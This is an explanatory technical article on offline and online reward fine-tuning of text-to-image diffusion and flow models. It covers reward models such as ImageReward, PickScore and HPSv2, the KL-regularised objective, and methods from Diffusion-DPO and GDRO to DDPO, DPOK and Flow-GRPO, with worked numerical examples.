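# Offline reward fine-tuning and online alignment of image generators, and the problem of fixed reward models

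## What is the difference between offline and online reward fine-tuning?

Reward fine-tuning trains an image generator further so that it tends to produce images with higher scores. The generator it starts from, called the base model, has already learned to turn text into images from a very large collection of captioned images. The scores usually come from a reward model, a program (most often a trained network) that takes a prompt and an image and returns a number meant to predict how much people would like the image.

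Developers use this second stage because the first only teaches the model to imitate its training data, which mixes good and bad pictures. Web captions also differ considerably from the prompts that people type. *ImageReward* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2023) lists resulting faults such as wrong numbers of objects, duplicated or distorted limbs, styles that most people dislike, and toxic content.

Offline and online fine-tuning differ in which images the generator gets feedback on. Offline fine-tuning uses data collected before training starts, either images with scores or preference pairs (two images for one prompt, with a mark on the one that a person preferred). In online alignment, the current generator makes new images throughout training, the reward model scores them, and the generator learns from the scores.

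### From noise to an image

Most image generators in this field are diffusion models or the closely related flow models. In a diffusion model, a network is trained to predict the random noise that has been mixed, in known amounts, into real images. To generate an image, the model starts from pure noise, x_T, and removes a little noise at a time, guided by the prompt, through x_T−1, x_T−2 and so on, until it reaches a clean picture, x_0. In the standard version, the network supplies the mean of a normal distribution at each step, and the next, slightly cleaner picture is a random sample from that distribution. Stable Diffusion and similar models do all this on a compressed version of the image and decode it at the end.

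A flow model learns which direction to move from noise to image and follows it, usually with no random draws along the way. *Understanding Reinforcement Learning-Based Fine-Tuning of Diffusion Models* (Uehara, Zhao and colleagues, 2024) explains that flow models are appealing because they take a more direct path, which can speed up both training and generation.

Reward models judge finished pictures, so feedback arrives only at the end of a long chain of steps. Xu and colleagues scored the network's guess at the final picture along a chain of 40 steps. The scores were low for every image up to about step 15, and they reliably separated good results from bad ones only after step 30. Although the probability of a single step is easy to compute, the probability that a diffusion model produces a given picture is not, because countless noisy paths lead to the same picture.

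### What a reward model learns from

Asking people to mark a picture out of ten is one way to collect opinions. Most builders of reward models ask instead which of two images suits a prompt better. The Bradley-Terry model, a standard formula for paired contests, turns those choices into scores. It assumes that each image x has a hidden score r(c, x) for the prompt c, and that the chance of someone preferring image x₁ to image x₂ depends only on the gap between their scores:

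P(x₁ preferred to x₂ | c) = σ(r(c, x₁) − r(c, x₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

Two images with equal scores have an even chance of being preferred. A lead of one point raises the chance to 73%, and a lead of two points to 88%. Training adjusts the network to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. *Alignment of Diffusion Models* (Liu, Shao and colleagues, 2024) expresses this as minimising the average of −log σ(r(c, x₁) − r(c, x₂)) over all pairs in which a person preferred x₁. The formula uses only the difference between scores, so adding ten points to every image for a prompt would change nothing. A raw score therefore means little without another to compare it with.

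Many papers use the same few reward models. To build one of them, ImageReward, Xu and colleagues took real user prompts from DiffusionDB, a public collection of prompts and generated images, and asked trained annotators to rank four to nine images for each. The rankings gave 136,892 pairs over 8,878 prompts. They then fine-tuned BLIP, a network that relates images to text, freezing some of its layers because it overfitted quickly. On prompts kept out of training, ImageReward agreed with the human choice 65.1% of the time, close to the 65.3% rate at which the annotators agreed with each other.

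PickScore was trained on the choices of people who were making images for their own purposes. To collect these choices, Kirstain, Polyak and colleagues (2023), in *Pick-a-Pic*, built a web application that shows users two images for their own prompt. The user picks one or declares a tie, and the application replaces the losing image with a new one. The training set held 583,747 such judgements from 4,375 users. PickScore is a fine-tuned version of CLIP, a network that maps texts and images to vectors in the same space. The score is the inner product of the prompt's vector and the image's vector, times a scale factor. PickScore matched users' choices 70.5% of the time, compared with 68.0% for human judges and 56.8% for random guessing, which scores above 50% because ties earn partial credit. Kirstain and colleagues call this performance superhuman, but rightly note that the judges did not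 know what the original user had in mind.

A single score, such as PickScore's, also blends many users' tastes. Pick-a-Pic records which user made each choice, and *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses those records to fit separate rewards for the 631 users with the most preference pairs.

Wu, Hao and colleagues (2023) built HPSv2, described in *Human Preference Score v2*, because earlier datasets were narrow. Those datasets held mostly images from Stable Diffusion and its variants, and their prompts relied on stock style words. For example, 28.5% of DiffusionDB prompts contain "artstation", the name of a website for artists. The team had ChatGPT rewrite the prompts in plain sentences, drew training images from four generators plus real photographs, and hired 57 people to rank and check them. They then fine-tuned CLIP on the resulting 798,090 choices over about 434,000 images. Its successor,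 *HPSv3* (2025), finds that the older data lacks high-quality real photographs, so it has no firm upper reference point for quality.

The LAION aesthetic predictor is older and much cruder. It is a small network on top of CLIP's image features, trained on absolute ratings of photographs and generated pictures rather than comparisons. *ReNO* (2024) points out that it doesn't take the prompt as input, so an attractive picture that doesn't match the prompt can score well. In Kirstain and colleagues' test, it did exactly as well as random guessing. Stable Diffusion's developers still used it to filter their training images, so some base models are already biased toward images it scores highly before any reward fine-tuning starts.

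Two other rewards check whether an image contains what the prompt asks for, rather than predicting preference. OCR accuracy suits prompts that ask for written words. A text-recognition program reads the image, and the score drops with each wrong or missing character. GenEval (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) checks objects, using 553 short prompts in six groups, such as prompts for a given number of one object or for two objects in different colours. An object detector finds the objects, simple rules check their number and position, and a CLIP model identifies their colours. An image passes only if every element is right.

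Those verdicts matched human annotators 83% of the time, while the annotators agreed with each other 88% of the time. The detector is less reliable on clip art and on overlapping objects of the same kind. The best model that Ghosh and colleagues tested in 2023 put two objects in the right relative position in only 15% of its images. *RAISE* (2026), a method that refines images at generation time with no extra training, scored 0.94 out of 1 on the whole benchmark, which leaves little room for improvement. GenEval also doesn't measure how good an image looks, so an ugly one can get a perfect score.

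All of these scores stand in for true quality, which is how good people would judge an image to be. The proxy reward is the score that training increases, and a held-out metric is a quality measure that was not used as the training reward. The same scorer can be used as either. For example, PickScore may be the reward in one experiment and the held-out metric in another.

### The objective that both approaches share

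Pushing the proxy reward up without limit invites trouble. The generator can lose skills that the base model had, or drift into reward hacking, where the score rises while true quality falls. The usual remedy is a KL penalty, a charge for moving away from the base model. Write p(x | c) for the probability that the fine-tuned generator makes image x for prompt c, and p_base(x | c) for the same probability under the base model. Training then looks for the p that maximises

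E[r(c, x)] − β · KL(p ‖ p_base)

The first term is the average reward of the images that the fine-tuned generator makes. The second, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, is the average of log(p(x | c) / p_base(x | c)) over those same images. It is zero when the two generators behave identically, and it grows as the new one favours pictures that the old one rarely made. The strength β sets the price. (Uehara and colleagues write α for it.)

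This problem has an exact solution:

p_opt(x | c) = p_base(x | c) · exp(r(c, x) / β) / Z(c)

Here Z(c) is the constant that makes the probabilities for prompt c add up to one. Written in terms of p_opt, the objective for each prompt is −β · KL(p ‖ p_opt) + β log Z(c). The second term does not depend on p, and the first reaches its maximum of zero only when p equals p_opt, so p_opt maximizes the objective.

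The optimal generator is the base model with each picture's probability scaled up or down according to its reward. Suppose the prompt asks for four wolves, the base model gets the number right one time in ten, and a correct picture scores one point more than a wrong one. With β = 1, the optimal generator is right 23% of the time. With β = 0.5 it is right 45% of the time, and with β = 0.1 it is almost always right. A picture the base model could never make keeps a probability of zero, however high its reward.

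The KL penalty is hard to compute because it needs the probability of finished pictures, and countless denoising paths can lead to the same picture. *DPOK* (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) uses an upper bound instead. It adds up the divergences between the two models at every denoising step, each of which is easy to compute, and shows that the sum is never smaller than the divergence between their distributions of finished pictures. Some methods omit the penalty. DDPO, an early online method, maximises only the expected reward. This is the case β = 0, in which the mathematical optimum is a generator that makes only the top-scoring pictures for each prompt.

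Offline and online methods can have the same target, p_opt, because its formula doesn't depend on a dataset. They can still produce different models because they estimate p_opt from different images.

### Fixed or fresh images, fixed or updated reward model

Fan and colleagues compared the two approaches, using 20,000 generated images and the same fixed reward model, ImageReward, for each. In the offline version, they generated all the images from the base model, Stable Diffusion v1.5, and then trained the generator on them, giving more weight to images that ImageReward scored highly. In the online version, DPOK, the generator made a small batch of images, ImageReward scored them, and an update made the high-scoring ones more likely. Each new batch came from the updated generator.

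Whether the reward model stays the same is a separate choice, and discussions of "online" training often run the two together. A fixed reward model is one that nobody updates while the generator trains against it. Crossing the two choices gives four combinations:

| | Fixed reward model | Updated reward model |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed images (offline)** | Reward-weighted training on stored images, as in Fan and colleagues' offline version | Diffusion-DPO, in a loose sense |
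| **Fresh images (online)** | DPOK | The feedback loop that Uehara and colleagues describe |

The loop at the bottom right has three steps. First, the current generator makes new samples, which receive real feedback, for example from a laboratory measurement. Next, the reward model is refitted to all the data collected so far. Finally, the generator trains against the refitted model, with a bonus for exploring regions with little feedback so far. The generator learns from real feedback only through the reward model, to keep the number of measurements down when each one is expensive.

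The top-right cell is nearly empty because, without new images, a reward model has little left to learn unless people judge the old ones again. Diffusion-DPO, which trains the generator directly on stored preference pairs, belongs there only in a technical sense. Rearranging the formula for p_opt gives r(c, x) = β log(p_opt(x | c) / p_base(x | c)) + β log Z(c). The last term is the same for both images in a pair, so it cancels in the Bradley-Terry formula. The generator can therefore serve as its own reward model, and this implicit reward changes with every update even though the human choices behind it stay the same.

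The distinction between fixed and fresh images is also less sharp than it looks in the table. Liu and colleagues, following the work on DDPO, note that reward-weighted training can run in rounds, where each round samples a set of images from the latest generator and trains on it. This is offline fine-tuning if there is only one round, and fully online if every update uses a new set. Most iterative schemes fall in between, because the generator changes during a round while the images stay the same. Even methods generally called online often make several updates from one batch, and correct for the difference between the generator that made the images and the one being trained. Reward models vary in a similar way, from being fitted once before training to being refitted in every round.

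### Two meanings of "offline"

Uehara and colleagues use "offline" in a second sense. In their offline scenario, someone fits a reward model once to a fixed set of samples with real feedback, and the generator then trains against that model. The generator can sample any number of new images during training, but the scenario is offline because no new real feedback arrives. By that standard, DPOK with ImageReward is offline, since ImageReward was trained on 136,892 pairs and not updated afterward. Fan and colleagues call it online, as do most papers on image generation.

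The two vocabularies reflect a disagreement about what the reward is. Scoring a new image provides new feedback if the ImageReward score is itself the goal. But if the score is only an estimate of what people want, the loop can run for months without learning anything new about them. Oddly, Uehara and colleagues take the first view when they turn to images, describing accurate, differentiable reward functions as standard in computer vision. That description is generous, since these models agree with human choices only about two times in three.

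The surveys define the two settings differently. Liu and colleagues separate them by when the feedback is collected, while Wu, Si and colleagues (2025), in *Preference Alignment on Diffusion Model*, separate them by how the training data is sampled. Wu, Si and colleagues explicitly count a generator as online if it gets its rewards from a predefined reward model, but they list PRDP as offline. PRDP trains a generator to predict the difference in reward between two of its images, and Liu and colleagues discuss it together with DDPO, as a more stable way to do reinforcement learning.

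From here on, "offline" and "online" describe only the images, as in most image papers, and "fixed" and "updated" describe the reward model. In these terms, DPOK is online alignment against a fixed reward model, and so is the "offline scenario" of Uehara and colleagues whenever the generator samples freely while it trains.

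## How do methods that train on a fixed dataset work?

An offline method computes a loss from a stored set of images, and training adjusts the generator's weights to lower that number. The simplest loss trains the generator to imitate good images more strongly than bad ones. Later losses compare stored images with each other, and most methods from 2026 are designed to extract more information from each comparison.

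### Weighting each image by its score

In *Aligning Text-to-Image Models using Human Feedback* (2023), Lee, Liu and colleagues used Stable Diffusion v1.5 to generate about 27,000 images from 2,700 prompts that combined an object with a number, a colour or a background. Human labellers marked each image as good or bad, depending on whether it matched its prompt. The base model was decent at colours (70.4% good) and poor at counting (34.4% good).

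Lee and colleagues then trained a small network on top of CLIP's features to predict the labels, with 1 for good and 0 for bad. To get more out of the labels, they also altered the prompt of each good image, for example from a red dog to a blue one, and trained the network to score the original prompt highest. The reward model could then score another 16,000 images without labels.

The generator then trained on this loss:

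L = E_gen[ −r(c, x) · log p_θ(x | c) ] + α · E_pre[ −log p_θ(x | c) ]

θ stands for the generator's weights, and p_θ(x | c) is the probability that the generator makes image x for prompt c. E_gen is an average over the generated images, and r(c, x) is each image's score. E_pre is an average over 625,000 captioned images from the pre-training data, and α sets how much they count. Lee and colleagues added the pre-training term because the generated images lack variety and the generator can overfit to them.

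As the previous section explained, the probability of a finished image is intractable to compute, so these methods use the denoising error instead. The negative log-probability −log p_θ(x | c) is at most a constant plus a weighted sum of the network's squared errors at each noise level. Each update adds a random amount of noise to a stored image, computes the squared error of the network's prediction, and multiplies that error by the image's score. An image with a score of 0.9 therefore gets nine times the weight of one with a score of 0.1.

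Lee and colleagues' method improved the match between image and prompt by up to 47% in human evaluation, but slightly reduced image quality. They suspected that reinforcement learning on fresh samples would work better, but put it off because it needs a lot of tuning.

Fan and colleagues used a similar loss for the offline side of their comparison and added a KL penalty to it in two ways. Both start from KL(p_base ‖ p_θ), which has the two models in the opposite order from the shared objective. The reversed order suits stored data, because it calls for an average over the base model's images, and those are the images in the dataset. Apart from a constant, this divergence is the average of −log p_θ(x | c) over those images. Adding γ times the penalty to the loss therefore just shifts every weight from r to r + γ. Fan and colleagues call this version KL-D:

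L_KL-D = E[ (r(c, x_0) + γ) · Σ_t w_t · ‖x_0 − f_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² ]

In this formula, x_0 is the stored image, x_t is the same image with the noise of step t mixed in, and f_θ(x_t, t, c) is the network's prediction of the clean image. The squared double bars mean the sum of squared differences. The fixed weight w_t is one over twice the variance of the random draw at step t. The shift γ must be large enough to make every r + γ positive, since a negative weight would make the loss fall as the network's error grew.

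With enough data and a flexible enough network, the generator that minimises this loss makes each picture with probability proportional to p_base(x | c) · (r(c, x) + γ). In the four wolves example, the base model draws a correct picture 10% of the time. If a correct picture scores 1 and a wrong one 0, the trained generator is always right with γ = 0, right 18% of the time with γ = 1, and right only 11% of the time with γ = 10. This target differs from p_opt, which would need weights of exp(r/β) instead of r + γ.

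The second version, KL-O, leaves the weights alone and penalises changes in the network's output:

L_KL-O = E[ Σ_t w_t · ( r(c, x_0) · ‖x_0 − f_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² + γ · ‖f_base(x_t, t, c) − f_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² ) ]

The new symbol, f_base, is the base model's prediction of the clean image. KL-D pulls the generator toward the stored images, both good and bad, while KL-O pulls it toward the base model's prediction at the same point. KL-O uses a looser bound and requires running the base model alongside the generator during training.

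### From preference pairs to denoising errors

Diffusion-DPO needs no scores, only preference pairs. It adapts direct preference optimization (DPO), a method that researchers first developed for language models. The derivation starts from the earlier formula for the optimal generator, rearranged to give the reward:

r(c, x) = β log( p_opt(x | c) / p_base(x | c) ) + β log Z(c)

Nobody can compute Z(c), because it is a sum over every possible image. But it depends on the prompt alone, so it cancels when the Bradley-Terry formula subtracts one image's reward from the other's. It would not cancel between images for different prompts. Write x⁺ for the preferred image of a pair and x⁻ for the rejected one. DPO puts the generator in training, p_θ, in the place of the unknown p_opt and minimises the Bradley-Terry loss:

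L_DPO = −log σ( β log( p_θ(x⁺ | c) / p_base(x⁺ | c) ) − β log( p_θ(x⁻ | c) / p_base(x⁻ | c) ) )

Each β log-ratio is an implicit reward, which is positive when the generator is more likely than the base model to produce the image and negative when it is less likely. Before training, p_θ equals p_base, so both implicit rewards are zero and the loss is log 2, about 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the preferred image and halves that of the rejected one, then with β = 1 the predicted chance of the recorded choice rises from 50% to 80% and the loss falls to 0.22.

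Unlike a language model, a diffusion model cannot compute these probabilities exactly, so Diffusion-DPO first replaces the finished image with the whole path from noise to image. The log-ratio for a path is a sum of T log-ratios, one for each denoising step, and each involves only normal distributions.

That raises a new problem, because the dataset holds the picture and not the path that led to it. Working out a likely path backward from the picture is intractable too. Diffusion-DPO therefore makes up a path by adding new noise to the stored image:

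x_t = a_t · x_0 + b_t · ε

Here ε is a fresh sample of standard normal noise, and the noise schedule sets a_t and b_t. The sum over T steps equals T times the average over a randomly chosen step. Since −log σ is convex, the loss of this average is at most the average of the single-step losses, by Jensen's inequality. Training can therefore use one random step per pair and minimise an upper bound on the loss for the made-up paths.

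What remains is a ratio between two normal distributions with the same variance, and this comes down to how far each model's prediction is from the truth. Define the relative error of an image as

e(x) = ‖ε − ε_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖ε − ε_base(x_t, t, c)‖²

where ε_θ is the generator's prediction of the noise and ε_base is the base model's. A negative e(x) means that the generator denoises this image better than the base model does, and the method treats that as a sign that the image has become more likely. The final loss, in the form that Lei, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *Personalized Safety Alignment for Text-to-Image Diffusion Models*, give it, is

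L_Diffusion-DPO = −log σ( −β · T · ω_t · [ e(x⁺) − e(x⁻) ] )

The weight ω_t depends on the ratio of image to noise at step t. For a flow model, e(x) uses the direction between image and noise instead of the noise.

Each update uses two stored images, a random noise level and four network predictions. It doesn't use a reward model or generate any images. The size of the update is proportional to the probability that the implicit reward currently assigns to the wrong choice, so pairs that the generator already ranks correctly by a wide margin have little effect.

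### Using the scores of a whole group

A preference pair doesn't record how much better the winner was. In *GDRO*, Wang, Chen and colleagues (2026) kept the scores and compared a group of images instead of two. Their base model was FLUX.1-dev, a flow model. They generated 16 images per prompt in advance and scored them either by OCR accuracy or with GenEval. The 19,653 OCR prompts alone required about 314,000 images.

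Take k of the images for one prompt, numbered so that their scores satisfy r_1 ≥ r_2 ≥ … ≥ r_k. Let s_i = −β · e(x_i) be the implicit reward of image i at a random step, with T folded into β. The simplest form of the loss considers only which image should come first. It turns both sets of numbers into probabilities:

q_i = exp(r_i / τ) / Σ_j exp(r_j / τ)

p_i = exp(s_i) / Σ_j exp(s_j)

The lower the temperature τ, the more small differences in score affect the targets. For three images with OCR scores of 1.00, 0.95 and 0.80, a temperature of 0.05 gives targets of 72%, 27% and 1%, while a temperature of 0.5 gives 39%, 35% and 26%.

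Training brings the p_i close to the q_i by minimising their cross-entropy, −Σ_i q_i log p_i. Since log p_i = s_i − log Σ_j exp(s_j), and the q_i add up to one, this equals

L_top-1 = log Σ_j exp(s_j) − Σ_i q_i · s_i

The full loss repeats the exercise for second place among the images that remain, then for third place, and so on:

L_GDRO = Σ_{i=1}^{k−1} [ log Σ_{m=i}^{k} exp(s_m) − Σ_{j=i}^{k} q_i(j) · s_j ]

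Here q_i(j) is the target probability that image j is the best of images i to k. The outer sum stops at k − 1 because only one image remains at i = k. As τ approaches zero, only the order of the scores matters, and the loss becomes that of the Plackett-Luce model, a standard formula for rankings that generalises Bradley-Terry.

DPO is the smallest case. With two images and r_1 greater than r_2, letting τ approach zero sends q_1 to 1 and q_2 to 0, which leaves

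log( exp(s_1) + exp(s_2) ) − s_1 = log( 1 + exp(−(s_1 − s_2)) ) = −log σ(s_1 − s_2)

This is the Diffusion-DPO loss. Wang and colleagues found that training was unstable with groups of two but stable with groups of four, six and eight. Their results for temperature are harder to interpret. The generator learned too little at 0.5, did best at 0.05 and collapsed at 0.025, but did well again at zero, where the scores are used only as a ranking. Some of these differences may be due to random variation between runs.

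### Why the best image can become less likely

If every implicit reward in a group drops by the same amount, the first term of L_top-1 drops by that amount, and so does the second, because the q_i add up to one. The two changes cancel, so the loss stays the same. The same cancellation removed Z(c), but it also means that these losses depend only on the gaps between the images' implicit rewards, not on their overall level.

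For example, if the relative errors are −1 for the preferred image and 1 for the rejected one, the difference is −2. If the errors are instead 3 and 5, the difference and the loss are the same, but the generator has become worse than the base model at denoising both images, including the preferred one.

Fu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusion-SDPO*, saw this happen when they trained Stable Diffusion 1.5 with Diffusion-DPO. The gap kept widening in the intended direction while both errors rose and the generated images got worse. To find out why, they looked at a single training step. Write g⁺ and g⁻ for the gradients of the two errors, meaning the directions in which a change to the weights raises each error fastest. A step of size η that lowers e(x⁺) − λ · e(x⁻) changes the preferred image's error by approximately

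Δe(x⁺) ≈ −η · ( ‖g⁺‖² − λ · g⁺·g⁻ )

Standard Diffusion-DPO corresponds to λ = 1. The product g⁺·g⁻ is positive when the same changes to the weights raise both errors. If it exceeds ‖g⁺‖², the bracket turns negative and the preferred image's error goes up. This happens only if the two gradients point in similar directions and the rejected image's gradient is longer. The difference in length can grow during training, because training keeps raising the rejected image's error and the gradient of a squared error tends to grow with the error.

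DPO causes the same problem in language models, where it tends to drive the probabilities of both responses toward zero. *Displacement-Resistant Extensions of DPO with Nonconvex f-Divergences* (2026) lists eleven earlier works on this tendency. Because probabilities must sum to one, whatever the two responses lose goes to other outputs. *Understanding the Impact of Sampling Quality in Direct Preference Optimization* (2025) calls the effect likelihood displacement and notes that DPO has no preference signal for responses that aren't in the data. The lost probability can therefore go to outputs that nobody has judged.

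Wang and colleagues met the effect in their own experiments. As the score rose, the best image in a group became less likely, though more slowly than the worst one. Their remedy is to add the ordinary training loss for the best image alone:

L_final = L_GDRO + κ · ‖v − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖²

Here x_t is a noisy version of the top-scoring image, v is the true direction between that image and the noise, v_θ is the generator's prediction of v, and κ is the term's strength (0.5 for OCR and 1.0 for GenEval). This term depends on the actual error for the best image, so a change that makes every image harder to denoise now raises the loss. It amounts to reward-weighted training with a weight of κ on the winner and zero on everything else. Wang and colleagues report that without it, the generator tended to reach high scores with visibly damaged pictures. The term makes a decline less likely but doesn't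 prevent it entirely, because the comparison part of the loss may still outweigh it.

Fu and colleagues instead weaken the push by reducing λ whenever g⁺·g⁻ is positive, so that the bracket in their formula cannot turn negative. In principle, this guarantees that a small enough step never raises the preferred image's error. But comparing gradients over all the weights of a large network takes too much computation, so in practice they compare gradients at the network's output and add a safety margin. This practical version does not have the strict guarantee.

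### Keeping the noise that each image started from

Diffusion-DPO has to make up the path from noise to image because preference datasets usually hold only finished images. For flow models, this missing information is easy to store because the prompt and starting noise normally determine the image, and the path is nearly straight.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2026) introduced PNAPO in *Offline Preference Optimization for Rectified Flow with Noise-Tracked Pairs*. They took 20,000 prompts from DiffusionDB and generated two images for each with the model they were about to fine-tune. They then used scores from HPSv2.1, an updated version of HPSv2, to choose the preferred image. Each record holds the prompt, both images, the noise each image was generated from, and the gap between the two scores.

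During training, a point on the path is a mixture of the stored image x_0 and its own starting noise x_T:

x_t = (1 − t) · x_0 + t · x_T, with t between 0 and 1

The relative error becomes

e(x) = ‖(x_T − x_0) − v_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² − ‖(x_T − x_0) − v_base(x_t, t, c)‖²

and the rest of the loss is the same as in Diffusion-DPO. The formula would look identical with freshly drawn noise. But then training would compare the two models at points that the generator may never pass through on its way to this picture. Lu and colleagues also present an inequality to show that stored noise gives a closer estimate of the true path. It holds as long as straight lines fit the stored noise at least as well as they fit random noise, which is a reasonable thing to expect of a flow model.

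PNAPO also varies β from pair to pair and during training. It multiplies β by 2σ(δr) − 1, where δr is the gap between the two scores, so a tied pair has no effect and a pair with a clear winner has nearly the full effect. A second factor stays at 1 for the first 1,000 steps, then falls gradually to one half by step 2,000. Lu and colleagues argue that a constant β pulls the generator back toward the base model more and more late in training.

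On FLUX, Diffusion-DPO reached a median PickScore of 22.97. Stored noise raised it to 23.06, the varying β alone to 23.00, and the two together to 23.19. The gains on HPSv2.1 are larger, but HPSv2.1 also labelled the training data. Training took 35.2 GPU-hours, compared with 422.4 for Diffusion-DPO. But the method needs images stored with their starting noise, so it can't use the human choices in a dataset like Pick-a-Pic, and a fixed reward model supplied all its labels.

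### Estimating how much better the winner was

ArenaPO, from *Arena as Offline Reward* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), keeps the human choices and tries to estimate, without a reward model, how much better the chosen image is. Preference datasets also record which generator made each image, so ArenaPO treats the dataset as a tournament between generators, like the public "arenas" that rank AI models by votes. It models each generator's quality as a normal distribution with a mean μ and a spread, which it updates after every comparison, and it treats each image as one draw from its generator's distribution.

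For a given pair, let m be the winner's mean minus the loser's, and let d be the square root of the sum of the two variances. Before anyone votes, the quality gap follows a normal distribution with mean m and standard deviation d. The vote shows that the gap was positive, which cuts off the lower part of that distribution. The expected gap is then

G = m + d · φ(m/d) / Φ(m/d)

where φ is the height of the standard normal curve and Φ is the area under it to the left of a point. With d = 1, a win between equal generators gives a gap of 0.80. If the winner came from a generator that is better by 2, the gap is 2.06. If it came from one that is worse by 2, the gap is only 0.37, so the method treats an upset as a narrow win.

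The gap enters the Diffusion-DPO loss as a margin:

L_ArenaPO = −log σ( −β · T · ω_t · [ e(x⁺) − e(x⁻) + ρ · G ] )

The factor ρ, which Li and colleagues set to 0.001, brings G to the same scale as the errors. A larger G means the generator has to separate the two images further to reach the same loss. All the G values can be computed before training, so they add no computation during training. Li and colleagues report a win rate of up to 79.0% against the original Stable Diffusion 1.5.

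The feedback they describe as fine-grained varies only with the generators. Two pairs with the same winning and losing generators get the same G, even if the winning image was slightly better in one pair and much better in the other. The loss still depends only on the difference between the two errors, so the margin does not prevent both images from becoming less likely.

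## How do methods that train on fresh samples work?

An online method repeatedly generates images for a batch of prompts, scores them, updates the generator's weights and discards the images. In their single-prompt experiments, Fan and colleagues ran 2,000 rounds, generating ten images in each and using them for five updates.

An online method can record the path the generator took to each image and the probability of each step, whereas Diffusion-DPO has to make up a path for each stored image. Online methods use these paths and their scores to update the generator in several ways.

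### Denoising as a series of actions

DDPO and DPOK use policy gradients, a standard reinforcement learning method, and treat each denoising step as an action. At step t, the generator takes the prompt c and the noisy image x_t and draws x_t−1 from a normal distribution p_θ(x_t−1 | x_t, c). The reward is zero at every step except the last, where it is the score of the finished image, r(c, x_0).

The goal is to raise the average reward, J(θ). A change to the weights θ doesn't alter the score of any given image, but it does alter how often the generator makes that image. Writing the average as an integral over whole paths makes this explicit:

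J(θ) = ∫ p_θ(x_0:T | c) · r(c, x_0) dx_0:T

Only the probability depends on θ, and its gradient satisfies ∇p = p · ∇log p. The gradient of J is therefore an average over the paths that the generator actually takes:

∇J(θ) = E[ r(c, x_0) · ∇log p_θ(x_0:T | c) ]

The probability of a path is the probability of its starting noise times the probability of each step. The logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the starting noise drops out because its distribution doesn't depend on θ:

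∇J(θ) = E[ r(c, x_0) · Σ_t ∇log p_θ(x_t−1 | x_t, c) ]

Each log-probability equals −‖x_t−1 − μ_θ(x_t, t, c)‖² / (2σ_t²) plus a constant, where μ_θ is the mean the network predicts and σ_t² is the variance of the step. An update therefore moves the mean toward the step the generator took, in proportion to the final score. The update uses only the reward's numerical value, so the reward can come from an object detector or a text-recognition program as well as from a neural network.

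DPOK also includes a KL penalty at each step, equal to ‖μ_θ − μ_base‖² / (2σ_t²). The exact gradient of this penalty has another term, because changing the weights also changes which noisy images the generator passes through. Fan and colleagues omit this term to save computation.

### Reducing the noise in the updates

The gradient formula is right on average, but an estimate from a few images is very noisy. HPSv2 scores, for example, are positive and often close to 0.27, so the raw formula raises the probability of every sampled path, good or bad. The usual remedy is to subtract a baseline, b, from the reward. Images that score below the baseline then become less likely, and the average gradient stays the same as long as b doesn't depend on the image being scored. The difference r − b is called the advantage, A.

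Gupta, Ahuja and colleagues (2025) explain in *A Simple and Effective Reinforcement Learning Method for Text-to-Image Diffusion Fine-tuning* that DDPO's baseline is a running average of past rewards for the same prompt. In some experiments, Fan and colleagues instead trained a second network to predict the final reward from the noisy picture x_t. For the prompt "A dog on the moon", this raised the average ImageReward score after training from 0.86 to 1.51.

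To correct for making several updates from one batch, both methods weight each step by the ratio ρ_t = p_θ(x_t−1 | x_t, c) / p_old(x_t−1 | x_t, c), where p_old is the generator that made the images. The correction becomes unreliable when the two generators drift apart, so proximal policy optimization (PPO), the algorithm that DDPO adapts, clips the ratio and maximises

min( ρ_t · A, clip(ρ_t, 1 − δ, 1 + δ) · A )

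If A is positive, the objective stops rising once ρ_t exceeds 1 + δ, so making the step even more likely doesn't increase it further. If A is negative, the objective stops rising once ρ_t falls below 1 − δ. Fan and colleagues and Gupta and colleagues both use a tight limit, with δ set to 0.0001.

Gupta and colleagues measured what these additions contribute by training Stable Diffusion 2 to give objects the colours, shapes and textures specified in the prompt. On unseen texture prompts, the plain policy gradient scored 0.636, adding a baseline raised this to 0.666, and DDPO, with reweighting and clipping, reached 0.691. On colour, the three scores were 0.644, 0.635 and 0.682. They conclude that the baseline helps, but only the texture results clearly support that.

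### Comparing images within a group

Researchers first developed group relative policy optimization (GRPO) for language models. In image generation, it computes its baseline from other images generated for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO brought it to flow models, and DanceGRPO applies it to both diffusion and flow models. In *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models*, Liu, He and Li (2026) count more than 200 papers in this line of work since mid-2025.

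The generator makes a group of images for one prompt, and the advantage of image i is

A_i = (r_i − mean of the group's scores) / (standard deviation of the group's scores)

Suppose four images score 0.9, 0.7, 0.6 and 0.2. The mean is 0.6 and the standard deviation is 0.255, so the advantages are 1.18, 0.39, 0 and −1.57. Training makes the first two images more likely and the last one less likely, and leaves the third alone. The update uses the clipped policy gradient, with each image's advantage applied at every denoising step.

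Dividing by the standard deviation removes the scale of the differences. Scores of 0.609, 0.607, 0.606 and 0.602 still give the same four advantages, although gaps that small may be only error in the reward model. If all four images get the same score, as often happens with a pass-or-fail reward, the group provides no signal.

Gupta and colleagues' method, LOOP, doesn't divide by the standard deviation. It compares each image with the average of the others, which gives 0.40, 0.13, 0 and −0.53 in the example. These are the gaps from the group mean multiplied by 4/3, so the choice of average matters less than leaving out the division. LOOP scored 0.786 on colour, compared with DDPO's 0.682, but it generated four images per prompt to DDPO's one. With two images per prompt, LOOP scored only 0.679.

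### Making a flow sampler random

A flow model's usual sampler is deterministic, so the same noisy image always leads to the same next one, and the policy gradient has no log-probability to differentiate. Different starting noises still produce different images, but this doesn't help because the starting noise has already dropped out of the gradient.

Flow-GRPO adds fresh noise at every step and removes a matching amount of old noise. Let t run from 1 (pure noise) to 0 (a clean picture), and let v_θ be the predicted direction from image to noise. The network's current estimate of the starting noise is then n = x_t + (1 − t) · v_θ, and a step of size Δ becomes

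x_t−Δ = x_t − Δ · [ v_θ + (σ_t² / 2t) · n ] + σ_t · √Δ · ε

Here ε is a new sample of standard normal noise, and σ_t sets the amount of randomness. Setting σ_t to zero recovers the original sampler. When the steps are very small, the old noise removed balances the new noise added, so the pictures at each noise level have the same distribution as before. Larger steps leave slightly too much noise, which can cause artifacts. Each step is now a draw from a normal distribution, so the policy-gradient formula applies.

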